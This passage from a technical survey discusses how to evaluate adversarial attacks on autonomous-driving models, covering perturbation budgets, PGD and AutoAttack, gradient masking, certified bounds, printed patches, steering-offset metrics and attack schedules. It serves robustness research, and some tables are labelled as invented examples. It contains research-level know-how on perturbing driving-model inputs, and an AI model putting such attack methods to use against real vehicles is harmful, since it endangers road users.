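The pixel scale matters even more. A budget of 0.2 is 51 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a fifth of one grey level if they run from 0 to 255. Many networks map pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 during preprocessing, which makes a budget of 0.03 about 4 grey levels instead of about 8 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who alters the camera feed rather than the network's input also needs a perturbation that survives cropping and resizing.

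Wu and colleagues leave several of these points unclear. They state their limit of 8/255 in the L2 norm, but it makes sense only in L-infinity. They also report results for ε from 0.1 to 8 without giving a scale. If ε is in grey levels, 8 equals the L-infinity limit and every attack is within it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the weakest attack is over three times the limit. The first reading is more plausible.

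Studies also differ in what the attacker can change. DERAIL changes the front camera image but not the side camera images. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark for driving models, includes an attack that also changes the internal features passed between parts of the network. It applies the same limit of 0.2 to features and images because no guideline exists for features. A change of 0.2 to an internal feature has no visible equivalent, and an attacker who could make one would already have access to the car's software.

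### Error across a range of budgets

Suppose a developer hardens a model at a budget of 4 grey levels. These invented figures give the largest steering error on one image at each budget:

| Budget (grey levels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1° | 3° | 6° | 12° | 20° | 25° |
| Hardened model | 3° | 3.5° | 4° | 5° | 14° | 26° |

Testing at the training budget favors the hardened model most, because training minimized the error at exactly that budget and nothing in the objective controls the error beyond it. At the training budget of 4, the baseline's error is 12° and the hardened model's is 5°, but the baseline is better at budgets of 0 and 1 and slightly better at 16. Plotting error from zero to several times the training budget shows both how much accuracy hardening sacrifices under weak or no attack and how suddenly its protection ends.

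A second useful summary is the smallest budget that causes failure. If failure means an error of at least τ, then for one image it is

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|:\ |f(x+\delta)-y^*|\ge\tau\}.$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two common definitions of robustness: the worst loss within a budget, and the average or median size of the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, $\varepsilon^*$. The two are closely related because the share of images with $\varepsilon^*\le\varepsilon$ is the failure rate at budget $\varepsilon$, so the median of $\varepsilon^*$ is the budget at which half the images fail. The median is safer than the mean, which has no finite value if even one image never fails.

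The choice of τ can reverse which model appears more robust. With τ at 10°, the smallest failing budget, interpolated from the table, is just over 3 grey levels for the baseline and about 6 for the hardened model. With τ at 2.5°, the baseline fails at about three quarters of a grey level, while the hardened model fails at zero because its clean error is already 3°. A weak attack also overstates the smallest failing budget, since it may find a failing perturbation of 6 grey levels and miss one of 4.

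Testing at a single budget can miss much of how GTRS-Aug's collision rate changes with attack strength. The rate was 11.4% without an attack, 30.4% at 2/255, 44.9% at 4/255, 50.6% at 8/255, and 54.4% at both 16/255 and 32/255. Nearly half of the measured increase came within the first two grey levels, below the budgets that most studies test. An attack with 50 steps at 8/255 did more damage than those at the two largest budgets, so the plateau is not the planner's worst case.

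Attacks with larger budgets are easier to notice. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that raising ε increased the attack's success rate against complete driving models but made the images less similar to the originals. Beyond the default budget, success hardly improved while the damage to the images grew. Large budgets are still worth measuring as a test of the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the budget until the attack always succeeds, because an attacker who can replace the whole image should be able to defeat any normal classifier. The steering model that ignores its camera is an exception, but it can be identified by its error on clean images.

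Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that reducing an accuracy curve to the area under it doesn't allow a fair comparison between models with different clean accuracy, because the area depends on clean accuracy. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) set a separate L-infinity budget for each model so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy. This works well for ranking attacks but would be useless for ranking models, because it gives them all roughly the same score.

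### A fresh attack for each model

Computing perturbations on the baseline and feeding the same images to both models favors the hardened model, because the baseline faces an attack built from its own gradients while the hardened model faces one built for another network. In Deng and colleagues' tests, transferable attacks succeeded only about 4% of the time on average when moved between networks that had not been deliberately hardened. A second baseline, trained in the standard way from a different random start, might also look robust in such a test, so it would be a good control.

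A perturbation $\delta_B$ made for the baseline still gives a valid lower limit on the hardened model's worst error:

$$|f_H(x+\delta_B)-y^*|\le M_H(\varepsilon).$$

A failure caused by a transferred perturbation is real, but a hardened model that withstands one may still fail under a perturbation made for it. For example, the hardened UniAD had an average planning error of 1.61 metres on images perturbed using the standard UniAD, and 1.78 metres under the strongest direct attack on camera images. Transfer tests are also the right way to test against an attacker who has no access to the deployed model, provided that both models face that attacker.

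Carlini and colleagues go further and ask for an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Earlier researchers tuned the default attack settings on other models, so those settings may work poorly against a new defence. If hardening changes only the model's weights, adapting the attack mostly means recomputing gradients and choosing new step sizes and losses. If hardening adds a filter or a detector, the attacker must also optimize through that component.

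To find each model's worst error, the search should continue on both models until further steps no longer find larger errors. The hardened model may need more steps to reach that point, so giving both models the same number may not test them equally. Cinà and colleagues count every forward and backward pass and give each attack an equal allowance, which is fair when comparing attacks with one another.

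### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD depend on the gradient, so they can fail against a model whose gradient is useless, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose preprocessing rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 17 grey levels. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. Yet a shift of at most 9 grey levels, up or down, is enough to move any pixel to a different multiple, and the network behind the rounding is no more robust than before.

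Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partially. To attack through a step such as rounding, they ran the model normally but treated the step as if it changed nothing when they computed the gradient. For defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed five warning signs:

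| Warning sign | Why it suggests a failed search |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many steps | Repeated steps should find at least as large an error |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| A larger budget does not increase success | Every smaller perturbation is still available |
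| An unlimited budget does not always succeed | The attacker could replace the image entirely |

A sixth sign is a ground-truth error that is smaller under attack than on the clean image. Such an attack has failed, because the attacker could always have left the image unchanged.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training passed Athalye and colleagues' tests, but networks trained only on FGSM can resist it by masking their gradients and still fail under PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was previously the strongest available.

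The baseline can have masked gradients too, which would make hardening look less useful than it is. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinarily trained networks that classify ballot marks. The networks were so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero. On another network, the attack's success did not rise steadily with ε. A steering network with a single unbounded output avoids the rounding problem, but a planner that turns scores into probabilities may not.

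### Making the search strong enough

The simplest check on an attack's search is to double the number of steps and see whether the error grows. Carlini and colleagues include this in their 2019 checklist, along with random starting points, different step sizes and at least one attack that uses no gradients. But the error can stop growing before the search has found the strongest attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps and found that with a fixed step size the loss often levelled off below what a better search achieved. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the average loss rose and flattened in much the same way for two hardened classifiers with very different accuracy under attack. A plateau shows only that one search has stopped improving, so it needs to recur at several step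 sizes and from several starting points.

Croce and Hein's remedy was Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress slows, and then resumes from the best point so far. Their AutoAttack suite combines two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search without gradients. They ran the suite on more than 50 published classifiers. For all but two, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

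AutoAttack can't be applied unchanged to a steering network, because one of its losses compares the scores of several classes and a steering network doesn't produce class scores. Auto-PGD's step rule and Square Attack's random search need only a number to maximize, so both could use squared steering error. FAB would need a threshold for failure. A driving study that lists "AutoAttack" should specify what replaced the classifier losses.

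The loss can matter as much as the number of steps. *Off the Rails* compared several attacks at the same budget of 8/255. On the planner GTRS-Dense, standard PGD on the training loss left the collision rate almost unchanged, at 8.0% against 7.9% without an attack. DERAIL, which rewards fast forward motion, sideways drift and sudden braking, raised it to 25.8%. The attacks even disagreed about which of two other planners was more vulnerable:

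| Collision rate | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| PGD on the training loss | 29.8% | 30.7% |
| DERAIL | 50.7% | 45.0% |

For a steering model, the attacker should try pushing the output both left and right. If the clean output is half a degree too far right, an attack on ground-truth error starts by pushing it further right, even if the output would barely move that way but would move ten degrees to the left. PGD may never reach the larger error on the left, because the error would first have to fall to zero. If the model outputs a planned path, the attacker can also try pushing the path forwards and backwards.

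The next step is to keep the worst result across attacks for each image, which Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls attack bundling. Suppose a left attack causes errors of 9° and 3° on two images, and a right attack causes 2° and 8°. The averages are 6° and 5°, so a study that picks the stronger attack overall would report 6°. Keeping the worst error for each image gives 9° and 8°, which average 8.5°.

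Random perturbations of the same size are an easy control to run, and they are as necessary for patches as for pixel attacks. In *Off the Rails*, a patch with random texture had an attack success rate of 47.8% on GTRS-Aug across all driving logs, close to the 50.8% of the optimized patch, so most of the measured success evidently didn't come from the optimization. The collision rates were more informative. They were 2.6% both without a patch and with the random one, and 9.1% with the optimized one.

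Guidance from 2025 and 2026 keeps these checks and adds a warning about software. Cinà and colleagues benchmarked 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result from all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A model could therefore seem much more robust because its developers tested it with the second library. Cinà and colleagues recommend keeping the best perturbation found during the search, whereas many libraries return the last one.

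*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on the 2019 checklist and on AutoAttack, run at several L-infinity budgets on 1,024 images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, concludes that no single procedure yet handles gradient masking across deterministic, randomized, multi-sensor and agent-based systems. It also describes a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved. Driving agents combine several of these difficulties, so passing AutoAttack on the camera network alone would be weak evidence that the whole agent is robust.

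### One budget for 97 quantities

The study by Mohan and colleagues at three intersections in Ingolstadt has no hardened model, but it is a useful test of how far a comparison between models can depend on the attack. At each crossing, the feed-forward network, the transformer and the GAIL network ran once clean, once under FGSM and once under PGD. The budget was 0.05 in the L-infinity norm, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. The attacks increased final displacement error, which was below 0.09 metres on clean inputs, by these amounts in metres:

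| Crossing | Attack | Feed-forward | Transformer | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FGSM | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 1 | PGD | 5.24 | 6.73 | 5.79 |
| 2 | FGSM | 1.87 | 1.86 | 2.90 |
| 2 | PGD | 7.93 | 5.30 | 7.91 |
| 3 | FGSM | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| 3 | PGD | 5.80 | 6.75 | 5.21 |

With FGSM alone, the models look almost identical except for GAIL at the second crossing. At the same budget, PGD raises the error about three to four times as much as FGSM does and separates the models clearly, but each model comes first at one crossing. Averaged over the three crossings, the PGD increases are 6.32, 6.26 and 6.30 metres, which gives no reason to prefer any model. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the models have markedly different robustness profiles, but the differences at individual crossings may partly reflect the traffic, because the clean errors vary between runs and so the inputs can't have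 been identical.

The budget is harder to justify, because the attack may change each of the 97 inputs by 0.05 regardless of its units. The inputs comprise four numbers for the car's motion, three for its position in the lane and the lane's curvature, eight for each of ten surrounding road users, and ten that mark which of those road users exist. In metric units and radians, a change of 0.05 is 5 centimetres of lane position, 0.18 km/h of speed or about 3° of heading. The same change in curvature (one divided by the radius) makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack can also set a yes-or-no marker to 0.95, a value that no working sensor system would produce.

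An error of 8 metres may therefore come mostly from one or two inputs for which 0.05 is a very large change. A better budget would limit each quantity separately, based on the size of ordinary sensor errors, and let the attacker switch only a few markers or none. Mohan and colleagues list attacks on individual inputs as future work. Until someone runs them, we know that these models are fragile to some input changes, but not whether those changes are small in practice.

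### Module-wise adversarial training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare hardened models with baselines. Their method perturbs the camera images and the features passed between the parts of the network that handle tracking, mapping, motion prediction and planning. All the perturbations maximize the model's total loss. During training, the method also adjusts the weight of each part's loss so that no part improves at the expense of the others.

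The table gives the average planning error over the next three seconds, in metres. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. The iterative attacks took five steps, with five random restarts.

| Attack | UniAD baseline | UniAD hardened | VAD baseline | VAD hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
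| PGD, L-infinity | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PGD, L2 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| PGD, L1 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

Hardening cuts UniAD's error under AutoAttack by 30%. For VAD, it adds 0.35 metres to the clean error and removes at most 0.11 metres under attack. The VAD results are also questionable because FGSM does more damage than PGD with the same norm, and the hardened model plans better under either attack than on clean images. The attacks may have maximized the total loss, as the training attack did, and made detection or mapping worse while planning happened to improve. Whether or not this is the explanation, the FGSM and PGD results do not measure VAD's worst planning error.

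Training used five-step PGD in the L-infinity norm, so FGSM, MI-FGSM and L-infinity PGD closely resemble the training attack. UniAD's gain shrinks to 0.10 metres under L2 attacks and 0.01 metres under L1 attacks. AutoAttack and the transferred attacks are better evidence that the gains extend beyond the training attack, since they differ more from it and UniAD's gain persists under them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks that perturb the internal features as well as the images. The most damaging one targeted the planning loss, and hardening reduced UniAD's error under it by 3.49 metres, or 58%. That implies errors of about 6.0 metres for the baseline and 2.5 for the hardened model, each well above the same model's worst result in the table. Access to the internal features gave the attacker an advantage, so the results are not directly comparable with those for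 AutoAttack, but the relative benefit of hardening largely persisted.

The tests were not fully independent of the training. The team chose the number of training rounds and the training budgets based on the error under L-infinity PGD at 0.2, one of the attacks in the table. This favours the hardened model at that budget, and the table has no results at other image budgets from which to judge by how much.

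The team also tested both models in CARLA, applying a single precomputed perturbation to every image. CARLA's driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Under attack, the baseline UniAD's score fell from 39.4 to 37.9, while the hardened UniAD scored 38.9. The baseline VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. The hardened VAD scored 35.4 under attack according to the results table but 26.9 according to the text, so hardening undid either most of the damage or almost none of it. Neither hardened model has a clean score, so one of the four necessary measurements is missing.

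### Patches and sensor interference

The budget for a printed patch consists of its size, where the attacker may put it and how conspicuous it may look. A limit on the change to each pixel isn't useful here, because a printed patch can contain any colours. DERAIL's patch covers half of the box around another vehicle in the camera image and can use any colours. The same patch has to work in every scene, and the optimization varies its angle, position and size at random so that it doesn't depend on one exact view. A study should also report the range of distances at which the patch is visible and the number of frames in which it appears.

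Results for patches and pixel attacks can differ completely. Across all driving logs, the patch reduced the overall planning score of GTRS-DP by only 2.9%, the smallest loss among the four planners. Under DERAIL's pixel attack the same planner lost 80.1%, the largest. Carlini and colleagues accept that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, but they consider it almost certain that a model which fails the pixel test will also fail realistic ones. GTRS-DP looks like a counterexample. However, one patch for all scenes is a much harder optimization problem than a new perturbation for every frame, so the search may simply have been too weak. (For complete agents there is the separate possibility that a rule discards the bent path, as happened in Wong and colleagues' tests.)

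Budgets for attacks that interfere with the camera itself need physical units, which describe the loudness or power of the source, its distance from the car and how long it operates. Sahu and colleagues tested two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, against attacks including Poltergeist, which uses sound to disturb a camera's stabilizer and blur the image, and ESIA, which injects electromagnetic signals. The blur from Poltergeist may change nearly every pixel by a large amount and still look like an ordinary camera fault, so converting it to ε would make a plausible attack seem extreme.

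### Certified bounds

Every attack, however strong, gives only a lower bound on the worst error. A certificate gives an upper bound $U(\varepsilon)$, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can cause a larger error:

$$A(\varepsilon)\le M(\varepsilon)\le U(\varepsilon).$$

For a linear model, the two bounds on the change in output are equal, because FGSM produces the largest possible change, which is easy to calculate. For a deep network, one way to find an upper bound is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could take. These ranges usually widen because the calculation includes combinations of values that no single image could produce. The final bound may therefore be far above the true worst error.

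A certificate can settle a comparison that attacks alone cannot. If an attack has pushed the baseline's error to 6° and a certificate limits the hardened model's error to 5°, the hardened model has the smaller worst error on that image at that budget, and no future attack can change that. If the certificate instead allows 9° and the best attack on the hardened model reaches 3°, the model's worst error could be anywhere from 3° to 9°, and the comparison remains open. This method requires only an attack on the baseline and a certificate for the hardened model, which helps because networks trained in the standard way are often hard to certify.

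For the smallest failing budget the bounds are reversed, so an attack gives the upper bound and a certificate gives the lower bound. If an attack causes failure at 6 grey levels and a certificate holds at 2, the smallest failing budget is above 2 and at most 6.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues noted that most certification methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best uncertified defences often seemed robust to far larger perturbations than anyone could certify. They added that these proofs usually cover a specific set of images. Certifying a driving model on every frame of a recording therefore doesn't prove that it is robust on new frames from the road.

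## Steering deviation over time

A steering error changes the car's heading, and the car then drifts sideways until the driver or the driving model corrects it. How far the car drifts depends on the direction and order of the errors, but mean absolute deviation discards both.

### From steering error to lateral offset

The kinematic bicycle model gives a simple estimate of the drift. It treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, and assumes that neither slips sideways. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $\ell$ its wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and $\varphi$ the error in the angle of the front wheels, in radians. On a straight road, the heading error $\psi$ grows at the rate

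$$\dot\psi=\frac{v}{\ell}\tan\varphi\approx\frac{v\varphi}{\ell}.$$

A car whose heading is off by $\psi$ moves sideways at a speed of $v\sin\psi\approx v\psi$. If the steering error is constant, the heading error after $t$ seconds is $v\varphi t/\ell$, and adding up the sideways motion gives the lateral offset:

$$z(t)\approx\int_0^t v\,\psi(t')\,dt'=\frac{v^2\varphi\,t^2}{2\ell}.$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a constant steering error of 1° (0.0175 radians) is 0.73 metres off course after one second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side and reaches the edge of the lane in about 1.1 seconds.

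If the error alternates between +1° and −1° at 20 frames a second, the mean absolute deviation is still 1°. But each error turns the car by only 0.28° and the next turns it back, so after one second the car has moved less than 4 centimetres sideways.

The formula follows the midpoint of the rear axle. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives the equations for the centre of gravity, which would move another 0.13 metres in this example if it lay midway between the axles. The same paper limits the bicycle model to lateral accelerations of up to $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road and $g$ is gravitational acceleration, and *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) still cites that limit. The 1° error requires 1.5 m/s², which is within the limit unless $\mu$ is below about 0.3, as it can be on snow or ice. At 30 m/s the same error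 would require 5.8 m/s², which exceeds the limit even on a dry road.

The steering angle must be the angle of the road wheels. Many recordings instead contain the angle of the steering wheel, which turns about 15 times as far in a typical car. A constant 1° error at the steering wheel would move the car only 5 centimetres sideways in the first second.

The formula also leaves out the model's corrections. A driving model that sees the lane shift to one side should steer back. If it steers back by 2° for every metre of offset and the attack adds a constant 1° to its output, the car settles about half a metre from the centre, where the correction cancels the added 1°. An attacker who recomputes the perturbation for every frame may also suppress the correction, so the true offset could be close to the formula's result or far below it.

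### Summaries that keep direction and order

When the error varies, every frame contributes separately. Let each frame last $h$ seconds and let $\varphi_i$ be the error in frame $i$ of $N$. That error turns the car by $vh\varphi_i/\ell$, and the car keeps the new heading for all the frames that remain:

$$z_N\approx\frac{v^2h^2}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(N-i+\tfrac12\right)\varphi_i.$$

In a run of 20 frames, an error in the first frame moves the car 39 times as far as the same error in the last frame, because the car has more time to drift.

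Kong and colleagues tested two printed signs. The McDonald's sign had a larger peak error than the Apple sign, but its mean absolute error was only two thirds as large. Applying the sum above to the 20 recorded errors for each sign gives an offset for the McDonald's sign that is less than half the Apple sign's, because most of the McDonald's sign's effect came in the last six frames. The recording was open-loop, so these offsets are projections for a car that never corrects itself.

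The following invented example summarizes the steering deviation of a baseline and a hardened model under attack in several ways. It covers one second of driving at 15 m/s and 20 frames per second. All angles are road-wheel angles.

| | Baseline | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation in each frame | alternates between +4° and −4° | +1° throughout |
| Mean absolute deviation | 4° | 1° |
| Peak | 4° | 1° |
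| Signed sum | 0° | 20° |
| Longest run above 0.5° on one side | 1 frame | 20 frames |
| Largest change between frames | 8° | 0° |
| Lateral offset without corrections | 0.15 m | 0.73 m |

By mean and peak the hardened model looks four times better, but its car moves five times as far.

The signed sum is proportional to the change in heading, so it separates a steady push from jitter. It can still miss a sideways displacement. If the error is +1° for ten frames and −1° for the next ten, the sum is zero and the car points straight ahead again, but it is 0.36 metres to the side of where it should be.

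The longest run is the largest number of consecutive frames in which the deviation stays on one side and above a threshold. It can be used to identify persistent errors without a vehicle model, but one frame just below the threshold splits a run of 20 in two. A study should report it with the threshold and the frame rate, since 20 frames last one second at 20 frames per second and two seconds at 10.

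The peak and the rate of change, $(\varphi_i-\varphi_{i-1})/h$, describe sudden swerves, which a real car may not be able to carry out. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, attacked openpilot's lane centring, which limits steering changes to 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if one attacked frame produces a steering command of 90°, the steering can turn by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives, which moves a car at 45 mph sideways by about 0.3 millimetres. (The bicycle formula gives the same figure if the 1.25° is at the steering wheel.) A large peak in a network's output is therefore weak evidence of danger unless it lasts.

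Filters weaken jitter further. *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou et al., 2025) tested driving agents in which each steering command is 90% the previous command and 10% the new one. With this filter, a constant push reaches 65% of its full size after ten steps and keeps growing toward 100%, while a push that changes sign at every step never exceeds about 10% and settles near 5%.

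### Recovery time

Recovery time is the time from the last attacked frame until the car is back near its proper course and stays there. The definition needs tolerances for both position and heading, because a car that crosses the lane centre at an angle has not recovered. It also needs a minimum time within those tolerances and a rule for cars that never return.

The tolerances have to be wide enough for both models' normal deviation in clean runs. The driving agent Transfuser averaged 0.23 metres from the lane centre in Sahu and colleagues' clean run, so with a position tolerance of 0.2 metres it would count as unrecovered much of the time even without an attack.

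A network that uses only the current image gives its normal output again as soon as the image is clean. But the car is still in the wrong place, so the network has to steer differently than it would have in the clean run. Steering deviation from the clean run therefore counts a good correction as damage. After the attack ends, an evaluator should compare the steering with the correct angle for the car's actual position. Models that carry information from earlier frames may also keep steering wrongly for a while. Sato and colleagues note that such memory is common in lane detection because lanes change little from one frame to the next.

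A hardened model can take longer to recover from an attack even if it deviates less during it. Training a network to react less to small image changes might also make it react less when the lane shifts in the image, though this would need measuring. The steering model that ignores its camera is the extreme case, since no displacement makes it steer back.

### What a plot of steering should show

A plot of steering against time can show most of this. For each model, it should include the clean output, the attacked output and the true angle, with lines marking when the attack starts and ends. If the attack is intermittent, the plot should mark every attacked frame. Both models should use the same axes, and the caption should give the sign convention because it varies between studies. Positive values mean left in Sahu and colleagues' plots of lane deviation but right in some studies of steering.

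Wu, Yunas and colleagues labelled the model's clean output as the true steering in their plots, which therefore show only deviation.

The plot must also show where in the driving agent the signal comes from. Wong and colleagues plotted two signals for each frame, the direction of the model's planned path and the steering command that reached the vehicle. Because of the GPS rule, the car stayed in its lane even when they replaced the planned direction with a constant left turn. A plot of the planned direction alone would have suggested a serious failure. The bicycle formula should use the steering command rather than the planned direction.

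In closed-loop runs, the cars are soon at different points on the road. At frame 200, for example, one car may be in a bend that another has not reached. Plotting steering and lateral offset against distance along the road, as well as against time, lets readers compare the cars at the same point.

### Steering sums, absolute differences and path deviation

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, were early to measure an attack over a whole drive. They painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and recorded 60 to 100 frames per run, at ten frames a second. They defined three measures over the frames in which the lines were visible:

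- The steering sum adds up the attacked steering angles with their signs. The attacker maximizes it to make the car veer right and minimizes it to make the car veer left.
- The absolute steering difference adds up the absolute differences between the attacked and clean steering angles.
- Path deviation is the L2 norm of the differences between the attacked and clean positions.

Only the steering sum keeps direction. The other two would give the same value to a swerve left and an equal swerve right.

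Boloor and colleagues then used each measure as the target of an automated search for damaging lines, with 600 simulated runs per road type. The table gives the share of unsafe runs, in which the car entered the opposite lane, left the road or crashed.

| Target of the search | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 81.8% | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| Path deviation | 35.4% | 76.2% | 42.8% |
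| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% |

The steering sum distinguished successful from failed attacks least well on the straight road, because later steering angles cancelled earlier ones. The model's training had included randomly shifted starting positions, so it steered back after veering off. In the left turn, a successful attack also made the car speed up, and the sums for successful and failed attacks were again nearly equal.

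These results show that absolute difference is a good target for an attacker's search. They are weaker evidence that it is a good measure of damage, since it includes the steering that brings the car back as well as the steering that takes it off course. Path deviation has a similar problem because it compares positions at the same frame number. If a car stays perfectly in its lane but drives 1 m/s faster than in the clean run, it is 5 metres ahead after five seconds, and those 5 metres count as deviation. Measuring only sideways distance avoids this.

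### Time-to-curb and its successors

Kong and colleagues instead measured time-to-curb, the time a car under attack would take to drive onto the roadside curb. They used a human driver rather than an autonomous car. The driver travelled at 5 mph, treated each second as one frame, and turned the wheel to approximately match the steering error calculated for DAVE-2. With the adversarial sign in place, the car reached the curb after 10 seconds and strayed at most 1.5 metres from a straight path. It never reached the curb with the other signs. The largest distance from the path was 1.09 metres for a sign made with RP2 (an earlier method for printed attacks), 0.47 metres for the original sign and 0.29 metres for random noise. Since the harmless original sign produced a larger deviation than noise, differences of about 0.2 metres probably reflect the manual procedure.

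Time-to-curb also depends on speed. If $s=vt$ is the distance travelled, the bicycle formula becomes $z\approx\varphi s^2/(2\ell)$, so the same errors at the same places produce the same path at any speed. A car takes ten seconds to travel 22 metres at 5 mph, but 2.5 seconds at 20 mph. A constant road-wheel error of just under 1° would move the car 1.5 metres sideways over that distance.

Later work replaced the curb with a fixed lateral distance and the human driver with a simulation. Sato and colleagues define success time as the moment when the attacked path is 0.735 metres from the unattacked one on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road. These distances put a typical American car over the lane line. An attack succeeds only if the car deviates this far within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. To simulate the drive, they compute the car's next position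 with the bicycle model, then shift and rotate the recorded camera image to match. Their printed road patches succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios, after an average of about 0.9 seconds. That average covers only successful attacks, so for a model that resists most attacks, it would leave out most of the results.

Success time measures distance from the model's own unattacked path, so, like steering deviation, it misses errors the model makes without an attack. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adds a benign failure rate, the share of clean simulated runs that stray more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path.

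Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, measure against the lane centre instead. Their end-to-end lateral deviation is the car's largest distance from the lane centre within one second of closed-loop driving. They compared it with the standard accuracy score for lane detectors, the share of detected lane points within 20 pixels of the truth, across 100 attacked scenarios:

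| Lane detector | Accuracy under attack | Largest lateral deviation within 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet comes third on accuracy but keeps the car closest to the centre. Its detected lines tend to stay parallel to the real ones, and a controller can follow parallel lines even if they are some pixels off. Without an attack, all four detectors keep the car an average of 0.18 to 0.21 metres from the centre.

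Sato and Chen also argue that accuracy is misleading in clean driving because it has a strong negative correlation with lateral deviation. But a useful accuracy score should rise as deviation falls. The attacked runs support their claim better, since the correlation there is weak, between −0.27 and 0.08.

Running a closed-loop simulation for every image takes a lot of computation, so Sato and Chen also propose a per-frame substitute. The simulated car follows the model's output for one frame and the true lane centre for the next several frames, and the measure is based on the car's largest offset. Its correlation with the full closed-loop measure is 0.93 to 0.97 under attack, where both rank the four detectors in the same order, and 0.38 to 0.93 in clean driving. The same method could work for steering networks and would account for the vehicle's motion with little more computation than an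 open-loop test.

Recent studies of complete agents still measure position. Wu, Lou and colleagues use deviation from the planned path as their main measure, and Sahu and colleagues report distance from the lane centre alongside the driving score. Distance from the lane centre can improve while the driving score worsens. Under one intermittent attack, Transfuser's mean distance fell from 0.23 to 0.13 metres while its driving score fell from 100 to 18. Lateral measures do not capture collisions with the car ahead.

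### Attack schedules

An attack schedule specifies which frames the attacker perturbs and whether each frame gets a new perturbation. A continuous attack perturbs every frame, while an intermittent attack perturbs every $d$-th frame, where $d$ is the attack interval. Sahu and colleagues used intervals of 1, 4 and 11 at 20 frames a second, so their attacks came every 0.05, 0.2 or 0.55 seconds. At the ten frames a second used by Boloor and colleagues, an interval of 4 would last 0.4 seconds, so studies should report the interval in seconds as well as frames.

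A burst perturbs a group of consecutive frames. For a car at 15 m/s with an error of 1° in each attacked frame, and no error or correction in the others, the bicycle formula gives these offsets:

| Schedule over one second (20 frames) | Attacked frames | Offset after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 20 | 0.73 m |
| Every fourth frame, starting with the first | 5 | 0.21 m |
| Burst in the first five frames | 5 | 0.32 m |
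| Burst in the last five frames | 5 | 0.05 m |

Five attacked frames can move the car 5 or 32 centimetres within the second, depending on when they occur. All three five-frame schedules leave its heading 1.4° off, so a car that did not correct itself would keep drifting sideways at about 0.36 m/s. In practice, the model receives clean images between attacked frames and can steer back, so an intermittent attack partly tests its ability to recover.

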